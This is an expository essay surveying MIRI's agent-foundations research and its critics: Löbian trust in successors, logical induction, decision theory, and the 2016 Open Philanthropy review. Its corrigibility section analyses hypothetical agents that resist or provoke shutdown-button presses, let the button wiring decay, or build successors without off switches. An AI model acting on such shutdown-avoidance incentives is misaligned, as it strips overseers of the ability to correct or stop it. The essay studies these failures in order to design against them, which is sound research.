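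Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. He thought people understand their values mostly through experience and empathy, so the best way to teach those values to a machine would be to interact with it in real life, a process that offers no guarantees. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any AGI efficient enough to run would be partly unpredictable.

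He proposed instead building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that watches for dangerous technology.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) turned this into a longer programme in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They wanted to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not, though they did not expect anyone to guarantee it. They recommended teaching an AGI ethics in stages suited to its development, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also wanted ethical theory and working software to advance together.

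Goertzel's plan lets humanity pause later if the experiments go badly, but in the same essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. Goertzel and Pitt supported this view by arguing that once a striking success had shown everyone the value of AGI, countries that banned it would fall behind countries that did not, and violations would be hard to detect. They therefore advised developing AGI sooner, while projects concerned with ethics could still lead and before others had the technical infrastructure to rush ahead by brute force. Developing AGI sooner makes sense as a way to win a race, but it leaves less time for the theory that the experiments are supposed to produce.

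### A modest method or a complete one

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued against the institute's plan in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) on the grounds that builders willing to use rules of thumb will win the race to AGI against builders who wait for a complete theory. Even if the institute finished its theory first, its programmers would have to make compromises to turn the theory into a machine that runs. These compromises can be large. Any real program based on AIXI, for example, has to replace an infinite search with a short one. The proof would apply to the original design, so somebody would have to show that it still held after the compromises.

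Some made-up figures show why an imperfect method could still be worth choosing. Suppose the institute has a 10 per cent chance of achieving full safety, and so of a good outcome. Another team has a 40 per cent chance of developing a method that is 40 per cent safe, so its chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. On these figures the imperfect method is the better choice, even though it would fail more often than not.

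This result depends heavily on the second 40 per cent. If the method's real chance of being safe is *s*, the imperfect plan's chance of success is 0.4*s*, which exceeds the institute's 0.10 only if *s* is above 25 per cent. If the designers had overlooked serious faults and *s* were only 1 per cent, the plan's chance would be 0.004, one twenty-fifth of the institute's.

Yudkowsky was suspicious even of much higher figures. In the 2013 conversation that MIRI released, he said that if designers could really get a complicated system to a 90 per cent chance of working, a little more effort would probably take it to 99.99999 per cent. He did not believe statistical testing could get a superintelligence even to 90 per cent, because it would act outside the tested conditions.

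Steinhardt disagreed about how much would go wrong outside the tests. He pointed out that no single small part of the brain makes its decisions, and that the rest of the brain keeps working after a piece is removed. He expected an AI that simply repeated what had worked before, with no check on its robustness, to be useless as well as unsafe, so developers would have to make it robust just to make it useful. Yudkowsky answered that people's brains are robust mainly to the kinds of variation their ancestors met, which did not include modern diets, and that people cannot edit their own code.

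Steinhardt also saw building safety in from the start and adding it at the end as two ends of a sliding scale. He thought that the more technical work is done on safety, the later developers can add it. That suggests a third plan, in which a team pursues the complete theory and falls back on an imperfect method if the theory is not ready. With the same made-up figures, and if neither effort takes anything from the other, the chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 0.24. A small institute could not fully meet that condition, but the field as a whole might come closer.

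A record of predictions would help to show how far to trust an estimate such as 40 per cent. Suppose designers gave each of 20 independent methods a 40 per cent chance of success, and other people then tried to break the methods in conditions the designers had never used. If the estimates were accurate, about eight methods should survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 27,000, so if all 20 failed, that would be strong evidence that designers overrate their methods. Eight survivors would support the estimates for machines of that kind.

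The most useful version of this test would apply methods developed on weaker systems to stronger ones, because Yudkowsky expected the increase in ability to cause problems. Developers have since gained much more experience of how trained systems behave in new conditions. Even a good record in such tests would not include the first machine that people could no longer stop, so the argument about speed would still matter.

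### Christiano's region of "good enough"

Christiano's alternative also relies on imperfect learning, but it does not have the machine maximise what it has learned. In 2017, Dewey gave a broad version of this alternative as his main reason for thinking that other research looked more promising than highly reliable agent design. He put his confidence in that judgement at about 75 per cent, with a question mark.

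In most machine learning of the time, developers trained a system to get good results and let its way of reasoning emerge. Dewey described training the reasoning directly, so that each step matches what people have demonstrated or is one they approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. It could also use the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people rely on when they are unsure, even if nobody had a formal theory of them.

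The second part of the proposal is caution. The machine would consult people more, and act more conservatively, if it met any of these conditions:

- The situation is unfamiliar.
- It has little confidence that people would approve of its reasoning or decision.
- It has little confidence in its prediction of what will happen.
- The action could do significant harm.

Christiano argued that the machine would not need an exact picture of what people want. Even a very rough understanding would be enough for it to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. He compared the possible interpretations of people's preferences to a landscape where a huge crater of good-enough interpretations surrounds the right one. A machine that starts anywhere in the crater would do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, which would eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

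A machine that reasons in ways people approve of would not need an exact utility function, because small errors would not have the same effect as in a machine that searches all possible actions for the highest score. Such a search tends to find actions that score well but that people don't want. The machine would not look for these actions unless people endorsed the search, and it could start with an incomplete account of people's wishes and improve it by asking.

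The approach assumes that asking people what they want reduces the machine's error about it. Suppose the error starts at 0.30 on some scale and each round of consultation reduces it by 20 per cent. After ten rounds it is about 0.03. If the machine's questions instead influence the answers, so that each round increases the error by 10 per cent, it reaches about 0.78 after ten rounds. The approach works only if the first case is typical. The machine also has to avoid manipulating people before it fully understands what they would count as manipulation.

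The proposal also assumes that a machine can recognise unfamiliar situations, that a series of steps that each look reasonable will not lead somewhere terrible, and that people can judge the steps. Christiano's answer to the last problem was capability amplification, which breaks a hard task into small pieces for many copies of a person-like reasoner and coordinates their work. If it works, the group can do or judge work that would be too hard for any one copy.

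### Objections to learning from people

One critic replied to Dewey that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. The critic guessed that the approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as the institute's research, and that several people had separate objections they had never written down or compared. During 2016, Christiano himself came to see robust learning, and one of his methods for dividing up tasks, as harder than a problem he had earlier thought the most serious.

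Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete. He was already writing code for it, and people had attacked his definitions of how to extrapolate a person's views. He thought coherent extrapolated volition had escaped the same criticism only because it was vague. This is a good reason not to count objections, but it does not show how many remain to be found.

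Dewey acknowledged that a safe machine far more powerful than people might also be much harder to build from learned rules than from formally stated ones, and that researchers had done very little work on the question. The critic added that if human overseers reject a powerful but dangerous technique, their machine may lose to a competitor whose owners allow it. The critic hoped that the institute's theory could draw developers away from designs that nobody understands. Another participant thought both approaches very unlikely to do that, and expected safety to greatly reduce performance whichever one developers used.

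The approach might need parts of the theory it was meant to replace. Dewey named logical uncertainty as one part that could turn out to be necessary for reliable learning, though he thought this unlikely. Because both programmes needed ways to learn reliably from data and to break difficult reasoning into safe steps, Christiano wanted researchers to work on those before decision theory or self-reference. He also claimed that anyone who solved the institute's problems would have solved capability amplification. The critic was not persuaded, because a theory for an agent with a definite utility function does not explain how a group of people unsure of their own values should divide up a task.

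## Which of the theory's problems have been solved

Even a machine that learns from people might need parts of the institute's theory, so it matters how much of the theory exists. Researchers have published results on four problems from the 2014 agenda: how an AI can trust a successor that reasons as it does, how to give probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, how to build an AI that accepts being switched off, and how an AI can work out what would follow from an action it will not take. They have made the most progress on the probabilities, for which they have a precise standard and an algorithm that meets it, though the algorithm is far too slow to use.

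### Trusting a successor

Suppose the self-modifying AI in Yudkowsky's argument reasons in a formal system, T, and is trying to build a smarter successor that will also act only on proofs in T. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms that all of the successor's actions will be safe, because the successor will do only what T proves safe and whatever T proves is true.

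The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem applies to any system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and it states that if T proves "if X is provable in T, then X", then T proves X. The proof uses a sentence, L, which refers to itself and means "if L is provable in T, then X":

1. Assume that T proves "if X is provable, then X".
2. If L is provable, then T can also prove that L is provable. Since L means that its own provability implies X, T can put the two together and prove X. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then X is provable".
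3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves "if L is provable, then X".
4. That statement is L. So T has proved L, and it can also prove that L is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves X.

Let X be "this action is safe". To rely on the successor's proof about the action, the AI needs T to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if it also proves the action safe directly. So the AI can trust the successor only about actions it could have approved by itself, one at a time, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. If T proved the same principle for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

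*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegating to another agent is harder than getting permission for a single action, because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the second might make. An AI rewriting its own code has the same problem.

One approach uses a series of systems. T<sub>1</sub> contains everything in T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true. T<sub>2</sub> adds the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An AI that reasons in T<sub>5</sub> can trust a successor that reasons in T<sub>4</sub>, which can trust one that reasons in T<sub>3</sub>. But each successor has a weaker system than its parent, and an AI that reasons in T<sub>0</sub> cannot approve any successor of this kind. Starting with a higher system allows more generations, but the series still ends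 at T<sub>0</sub>.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. One construction uses an unspecified whole number, κ, and requires each agent to prove only that nothing unsafe will happen for κ steps. If a successor proves something about κ, its parent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. So when a successor proves that κ steps will be safe, its parent can conclude that κ − 1 will be, and adding the parent's own step brings the total back to κ. Every agent in the chain can therefore use the same system. The drawback is that no agent ever proves that the chain will always be safe, and none can prove that its own system is consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying puzzles only partly resolved.

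Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put part of this idea into working software in 2015. They added a principle of the form "if this statement is provable, then it is true" to HOL4, a program that checks proofs. To justify the principle, they had to assume that an extremely large infinite set exists, an assumption that does not follow from HOL4's ordinary axioms. To let a system replace itself repeatedly, they needed an infinite series of such assumptions. Mathematicians use assumptions like these, but an AI that relied on them would have no proof that they were consistent.

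Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of a few standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. Any such logic has to give up one of the rules about provability that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, so the designer has to decide which kind of self-knowledge the agent can do without.

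Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Soares and Fallenstein warned a year later that many similar obstacles reappear in early versions of probabilistic logic. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gave the first positive results for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Its properties "tile" if it does not want to change them when it can.

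Their simplest theorem assumes that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it and scores equally well. An agent that chooses its whole plan at once will therefore never strictly prefer to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and has no later decisions to trust.

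They also studied an agent that decides one response at a time, knowing that its later decisions will follow the same rule but not what they will be. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is green is *q*, it expects $10*q* from green and $5(1 − *q*) from red. When *q* is below one third, it will choose red and may miss the $10.

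The theorem for this agent must assume that such failures do not occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes exactly one future response, and that the agent values a later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their results sketches and say that theorems of this kind are far from yielding practical advice. Few people seem to be working on them, and *Seeking Collaborators*, an online appeal for help with the tiling problem, reports that the project has no funding.

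Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) that no program that always finishes can accept every update that makes an AI better and reject all others. As in Turing's proof about the halting problem, they construct a case that the program gets wrong, here an update that performs badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it. The task remains impossible even if the program may make random errors up to a third of the time. It also remains impossible if the program only has to choose one good update from a list of proposals, when those proposals can depend on the program.

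Like the impossibility arguments about containing a superintelligence, this still allows for a cautious program that accepts only the updates it can prove good and misses some other good ones. Moser and colleagues also recover a guarantee if the program has a limited test and a limited list of proposals, because it can then try everything. But the guarantee covers only the test score, and they show that each update in a chain can raise that score while lowering true performance. Suppose a test covers 1,000 of a million tasks, and each update gains one task on the test and loses ten outside it. After 100 updates, the AI does 100 more of the tested tasks and 1,000 fewer of the others.

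### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. Every provable statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1, so every provable statement must have probability 1. A refutable statement must have probability 0, because its negation is provable. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might sensibly say 10 per cent, but the theory allows only 0 or 1.

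Garrabrant and colleagues therefore looked for a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 10 per cent is a price of 10 cents. Each day a slow process publishes some new theorems, the reasoner sets its prices, and traders buy and sell. Each trader is a computer program that must work out its orders for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

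A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Suppose a reasoner kept pricing 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents after a proof had appeared. A trader that bought one share every day would gain 50 cents a day for ever, having risked only what it spent before the proof appeared.

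Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents. A trader that buys ten of each spends $5 and holds shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true. So to meet the criterion, the reasoner must make its probabilities consistent with each other as well as get individual statements right.

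The digits of π show how this works when there is no pattern to find. On day *n*, the reasoner prices the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7. If no efficient method can predict such digits, about a tenth of these claims will be true. A trader could then make about 10 cents a share on average by selling if the reasoner kept pricing the claims at 20 cents, or profit by buying if it kept pricing them at 5 cents. So the prices have to settle at about 10 cents for late digits. Once somebody has calculated a particular digit, the price of its claim moves towards 0 or $1.

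Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It works roughly like this:

1. Make a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Give each trader a budget, with less weight to traders further down the list, and combine them into one large trader. If any trader on the list can exploit the market, the combined trader can too.
3. On day *n*, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars.

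The combined trader's gains over all days are then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds $1. It cannot exploit the market, so neither can any trader on the list. Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

The same rule deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is false. The market would have no stable price if traders switched abruptly at 50 cents, but it can settle if they switch gradually.

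Many useful properties follow from this one criterion. The probabilities converge and become fully consistent in the limit. They also become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general and each run takes far longer than the last. The reasoner will eventually notice the pattern. From then on, by day *n*, it will be nearly sure that the program outputs one of these numbers on input *n*, long before that run finishes. It also learns to trust the system that supplies its theorems and, in most cases, its own future beliefs. Löb's theorem would prevent it from proving that its reasoning is sound, but it gradually becomes confident of this, much as human mathematicians do.

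These major results answer most of the agenda's question about what good reasoning under logical uncertainty looks like, but they give no useful idea of how long the reasoner takes to become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable formula gives, for every provable statement, the number of days before its price stays within a given distance of $1. If such a formula existed, a computer could use it to find out whether any given statement was provable. It would search for a proof while also looking for a day after the formula's deadline when the price was still too low. One of the searches would always succeed, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every statement.

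The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues described its running time as "abysmal" and did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which uses the same basic idea as many practical methods of combining forecasts. Their algorithm also has no way to focus its computation on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers.

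In 2025 Demski and colleagues still took logical induction as their starting point for this problem. They found its early beliefs a serious difficulty, because its probabilities can be almost anything before the reasoner has had time to think. This matters a great deal for an updateless agent, which judges every action by the beliefs it started with, but little for an agent that acts on its latest beliefs.

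### An AI that accepts being switched off

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky studied an agent that acts, sees whether people have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has one utility function for its normal task and another for shutting down. If pressing the button simply switches the agent from the first function to the second, the agent has a reason to interfere with the button. An agent that expects 60 points from the task and 10 from shutting down will try to stop people pressing it, while one that expects the reverse will try to get it pressed.

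Armstrong's utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two cases equal. Suppose that the agent expects an average of *n* points if nobody presses the button and *s* points if somebody does. The correction gives it an extra *n* − *s* points after a press. If the chance of a press is *p*, its expected score is:

(1 − *p*)*n* + *p*(*s* + *n* − *s*) = *n*

The chance of a press has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing just by changing that chance. But it can still gain by changing *when* people press. Suppose the agent runs a factory, and demand is equally likely to be strong, which gives 100 points, or weak, which gives 20. If presses are unrelated to demand, *n* is 60. If the agent gets people to press the button whenever demand is weak, only the strong cases are left without a press, and *n* rises to 100. The agent therefore has a reason to get itself switched off when demand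 is weak, even though this improves nothing.

Designers can remove this incentive by basing the correction on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, counting both strong and weak demand. The average then stays at 60. But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the wiring would lose it one point, the agent will let the wiring fail. It may also build a successor without a button if that loses fewer points. Soares and his co-authors wanted an agent that would pass its shutdown behaviour on to anything it built, and none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

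Another approach makes the machine unsure of its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley considered a machine that does not know how good its plan is for a person. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the person knows the plan's value, the person will allow the plan in the good case and stop it in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, which gives the machine a reason not to disable its off switch.

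The benefit disappears if the machine is certain about the plan, and it shrinks if the person often judges badly. Soares and Fallenstein had also pointed out that an AI that learns its values from people still has an incentive to resist changes to how it learns them. If that learning method is faulty, the AI may accept guidance on everything else but resist having the fault corrected.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting certain ordinary conditions will, in some situations, try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even if they must give up something they value to do so. The difficulty therefore does not depend on a poor choice of utility function. One of the conditions, a standard assumption about rational agents, is that they can rank any two options or are exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposed dropping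 this condition by training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, while still having preferences between outcomes in which the shutdown comes at the same time. Developers would have to show that a capable agent keeps such preferences as it learns.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to people, keeping its off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little effect on its surroundings, and doing its task. The weights ensure that no gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 point and disobeying loses 100, the agent will never disobey for the sake of the task.

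Nayebi proved that this agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. A further theorem, which covers many steps and agents that create other agents, limits the probability of a safety violation even if training gets the scores slightly wrong. The limit depends on the size of those errors. This goes well beyond the 2015 paper, which had no design that met its requirements even in a small example. But somebody still has to train a machine to recognise deference, honesty and a small effect in situations it has never met. If the deference score is badly wrong in such a situation, putting it first makes the agent follow the wrong score more firmly. Nayebi also proved that no general method can tell whether an agent that attackers have altered will ever violate corrigibility, though a check over a fixed period is possible.

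### Decisions when somebody can predict them

In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor offers someone two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the person chooses. Under causal decision theory, the person should take both, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and the clear box adds $1,000 either way.

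Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a calculation and chooses the output that would lead to the best results everywhere that calculation takes place. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also worked through the calculation to make its prediction, so the agent should count the effect on the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000. By the same reasoning, the agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

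This problem is connected to self-trust. An agent that followed causal decision theory and expected to meet the predictor would want to turn itself into an agent that takes one box, if it could do so before the prediction. Demski and colleagues regard a theory that recommends its own replacement as inconsistent in a sense. This is also a practical problem for an AI that can rewrite itself, because people who had studied the original agent would not know how its replacement makes decisions.

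Researchers have solved one part of the problem in a precise setting. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which also prevents an AI from trusting its successor. If "both cooperate" is provable, each will find the proof and cooperate. This if-then statement can itself be proved, and by Löb's theorem, whenever "if X is provable, then X" can be proved, so can X. FairBot does not need its opponent to be an exact copy, and as long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can betray it while it cooperates.

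The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised functional decision theory in 2018. In one of his examples, a man has to decide whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man might never have existed. He would rather live miserably than not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Schwarz thought this was bad advice for someone who already exists, and that people who followed the theory ended up worse off than people who did not.

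William MacAskill, another philosopher, gave a starker example in 2019. Someone must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the person can see a bomb in it that would kill them. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected them to choose the right-hand box, and it is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong, because the person can see that it means certain death.

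MacAskill also objected that the theory's recommendations depend on details that should not matter. Under the theory, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent's reasoning, but both boxes if an equally accurate predictor relies on a trait that happens to match people's choices, such as nationality. There may also be no fact about whether a physical process is running a particular calculation, because the answer can depend on how somebody interprets the process.

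Demski replied to MacAskill online, mainly by defending updateless decision theory, which he considered a clearer version of the same idea. He argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should also explain how agents come to be in it, and should judge a rule by how well it does over all the cases. Agents who always take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb there, because the predictor almost always predicts their choice correctly. One in a trillion trillion dies, and the rest save the $100 that agents who always take the right-hand box pay. Demski also thought other decision theories have the same difficulty determining which calculation a physical process is running.

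Demski's reply shows that the advice is sensible for someone choosing a rule in advance. MacAskill asked whether a person already looking at the bomb should follow the rule, and the reply does not show that they should. The two questions are more alike for the designer of an AI, who does choose the rule beforehand. But a designer might still not want a machine that accepts certain destruction because of how other cases would have turned out.

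Supporters accept another of Schwarz's objections as an open problem. To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to consider what would follow if its calculation had a different output. But the output of a calculation is a mathematical fact, so this is like asking what would follow if 7 were an even number. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the question has no useful answer.

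The difficulty can lead an agent to make a bad choice even in a simple case. Suppose an agent has to take either $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about what it would get. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. It may then take the $5 because of that proof, which makes the proof correct. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma in which an agent that always goes along with a proof about its own action is exposed to such spurious proofs, but one willing to defy the proof is exposed to a different kind of trap.

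In practice, people reason well about what would follow from a false mathematical statement. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could explain what would follow if it were false without concluding that 1 would equal 2. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would give similarly reasonable answers while a question was still open, but they could not guarantee it. In the end, their reasoner gives a false statement a probability of zero, and its conclusions about what would follow from that statement need not make sense.

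More recent work has tried to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. Demski and colleagues start from a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent willing to pay gains $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads.

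In a variant of this problem, the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the expected loss (10 × 10/11) equals the expected gain (100 × 1/11). If the predictor averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own mathematical thinking in the same way, using what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. This would stop its poor early beliefs from controlling everything it did later. They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only been thinking. Demski made an earlier attempt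 with Martín Soto, but Demski and colleagues call the resulting version of the theory "not a very good one".

### Where each problem stands

| Problem | Solved | Partly solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a successor | Why an agent cannot prove in general that its own formal system is trustworthy | Endless chains of agents that use weakened goals or extra axioms; tiling theorems for updateless agents under strong assumptions | A theorem for an agent with limited computing power that learns and cannot judge its future choices exactly |
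| Logical uncertainty | A precise criterion, and an algorithm that meets it | Trust in one's own future beliefs; reasonable beliefs long before proof | A method that is fast enough to use, has known error at a given time and can concentrate on a chosen question |
| Corrigibility | Why simple utility indifference fails; when an uncertain machine should defer to a well-informed person | Nayebi's ranked scores, if training gets them nearly right; Thornley's incomplete preferences | A way to define and train deference that holds in new situations and passes to successors |
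| Decision theory | Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code | Updateless choice when the possible situations and their probabilities are known | What would follow if a calculation had a different output; updateless choice under logical uncertainty |

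## How outsiders and the institute itself judged the progress

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give the institute, but its staff could not tell how good the research was. MIRI worked outside universities on problems that often fit no established field, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its results. Open Philanthropy set up an extensive review, and before the outside reviewers received the papers, Soares wrote down what he expected them to think. Readers can therefore check how well he understood his critics.

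### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much solving the agenda's problems would reduce the danger from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. It examined five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-trust in the HOL4 proof checker
- *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on giving consistent probabilities to related mathematical statements
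- a paper on online learning, about making predictions when the answers may take a very long time to arrive
- Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on optimal predictors, a theory of the best estimates a program can make in limited time
- logical induction, which nobody had yet written up

Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, another machine learning researcher, acted as technical advisers. Two of them examined each of the four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Dewey spent his 100 hours on the agenda as a whole. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

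The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, though some thought it would be helpful but difficult. They strongly agreed that the agenda had poor prospects if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. Most reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and they expected a supervised student to produce substantially more.

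Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. Its staff thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and much of their reasoning had little to do with the five results. They wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, to support an unusual point of view, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. They also thought their judgement of the research might be wrong.

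They were also concerned that hardly anyone at MIRI had practical experience of machine learning, and they believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety.

### How well Soares predicted the reviews

Soares sent his forecasts to Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. For each written paper, he estimated the chance that an outside reviewer would consider it good, bad or "meh":

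| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust in HOL4 | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive work that few computer scientists could do |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One outsider liked the general area but not the particular problems; another was "not extremely impressed" |
| Online learning | 8% | 57% | 35% | One outsider found problems in the proofs; another thought the paper added very little |
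| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

The HOL4 paper had one outside review and the others had two each. If the percentages apply to each review separately, Soares expected about one good review out of seven. The reviewers did not use his labels, but one good review and a few mixed ones is close to what he predicted. He was wrong about which paper would do best. But the HOL4 paper had only one reviewer, so a result he had given a 10 per cent chance is only weak evidence that he misjudged the paper's reception.

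Soares had expected most readers not to understand the HOL4 paper, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to get around Gödel's theorem. Its outside reviewer did understand it, and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. The reviewer also warned that the method might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

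He made a more serious mistake about the online-learning paper when he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. One outside reviewer wrote that the proofs contained several problems and did not establish the result, though they could probably be repaired with considerable effort. One problem involved a limit on the chance that a random total reaches some threshold. The limit holds for a threshold chosen in advance, but the proof used one that depended on the random data. The reviewer gave the example of a threshold equal to the total, which the total always reaches even though the formula gives a probability below 1.

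Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications on two of the reviewer's other points. Soares's reply did not mention the threshold or the reviewer's suggested fix for it. His forecast failed only in part, because the reviewer questioned the proof but did not claim that the theorem was false.

Soares accurately predicted one complaint about this paper, that it ignored obvious simplifications from existing research on online learning. Both an adviser and an outsider said something similar. Soares thought those simplifications would have changed the problem MIRI was trying to solve.

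He was more hopeful about Open Philanthropy's own advisers. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 per cent chance, and the HOL4 paper a 50 per cent chance, of impressing them as progress on MIRI's agenda. But he gave the papers only a 20 and 15 per cent chance, respectively, of seeming important for reducing the danger from AI. So he largely foresaw that the advisers would doubt the agenda's value, but was unsure whether they would be impressed by its progress.

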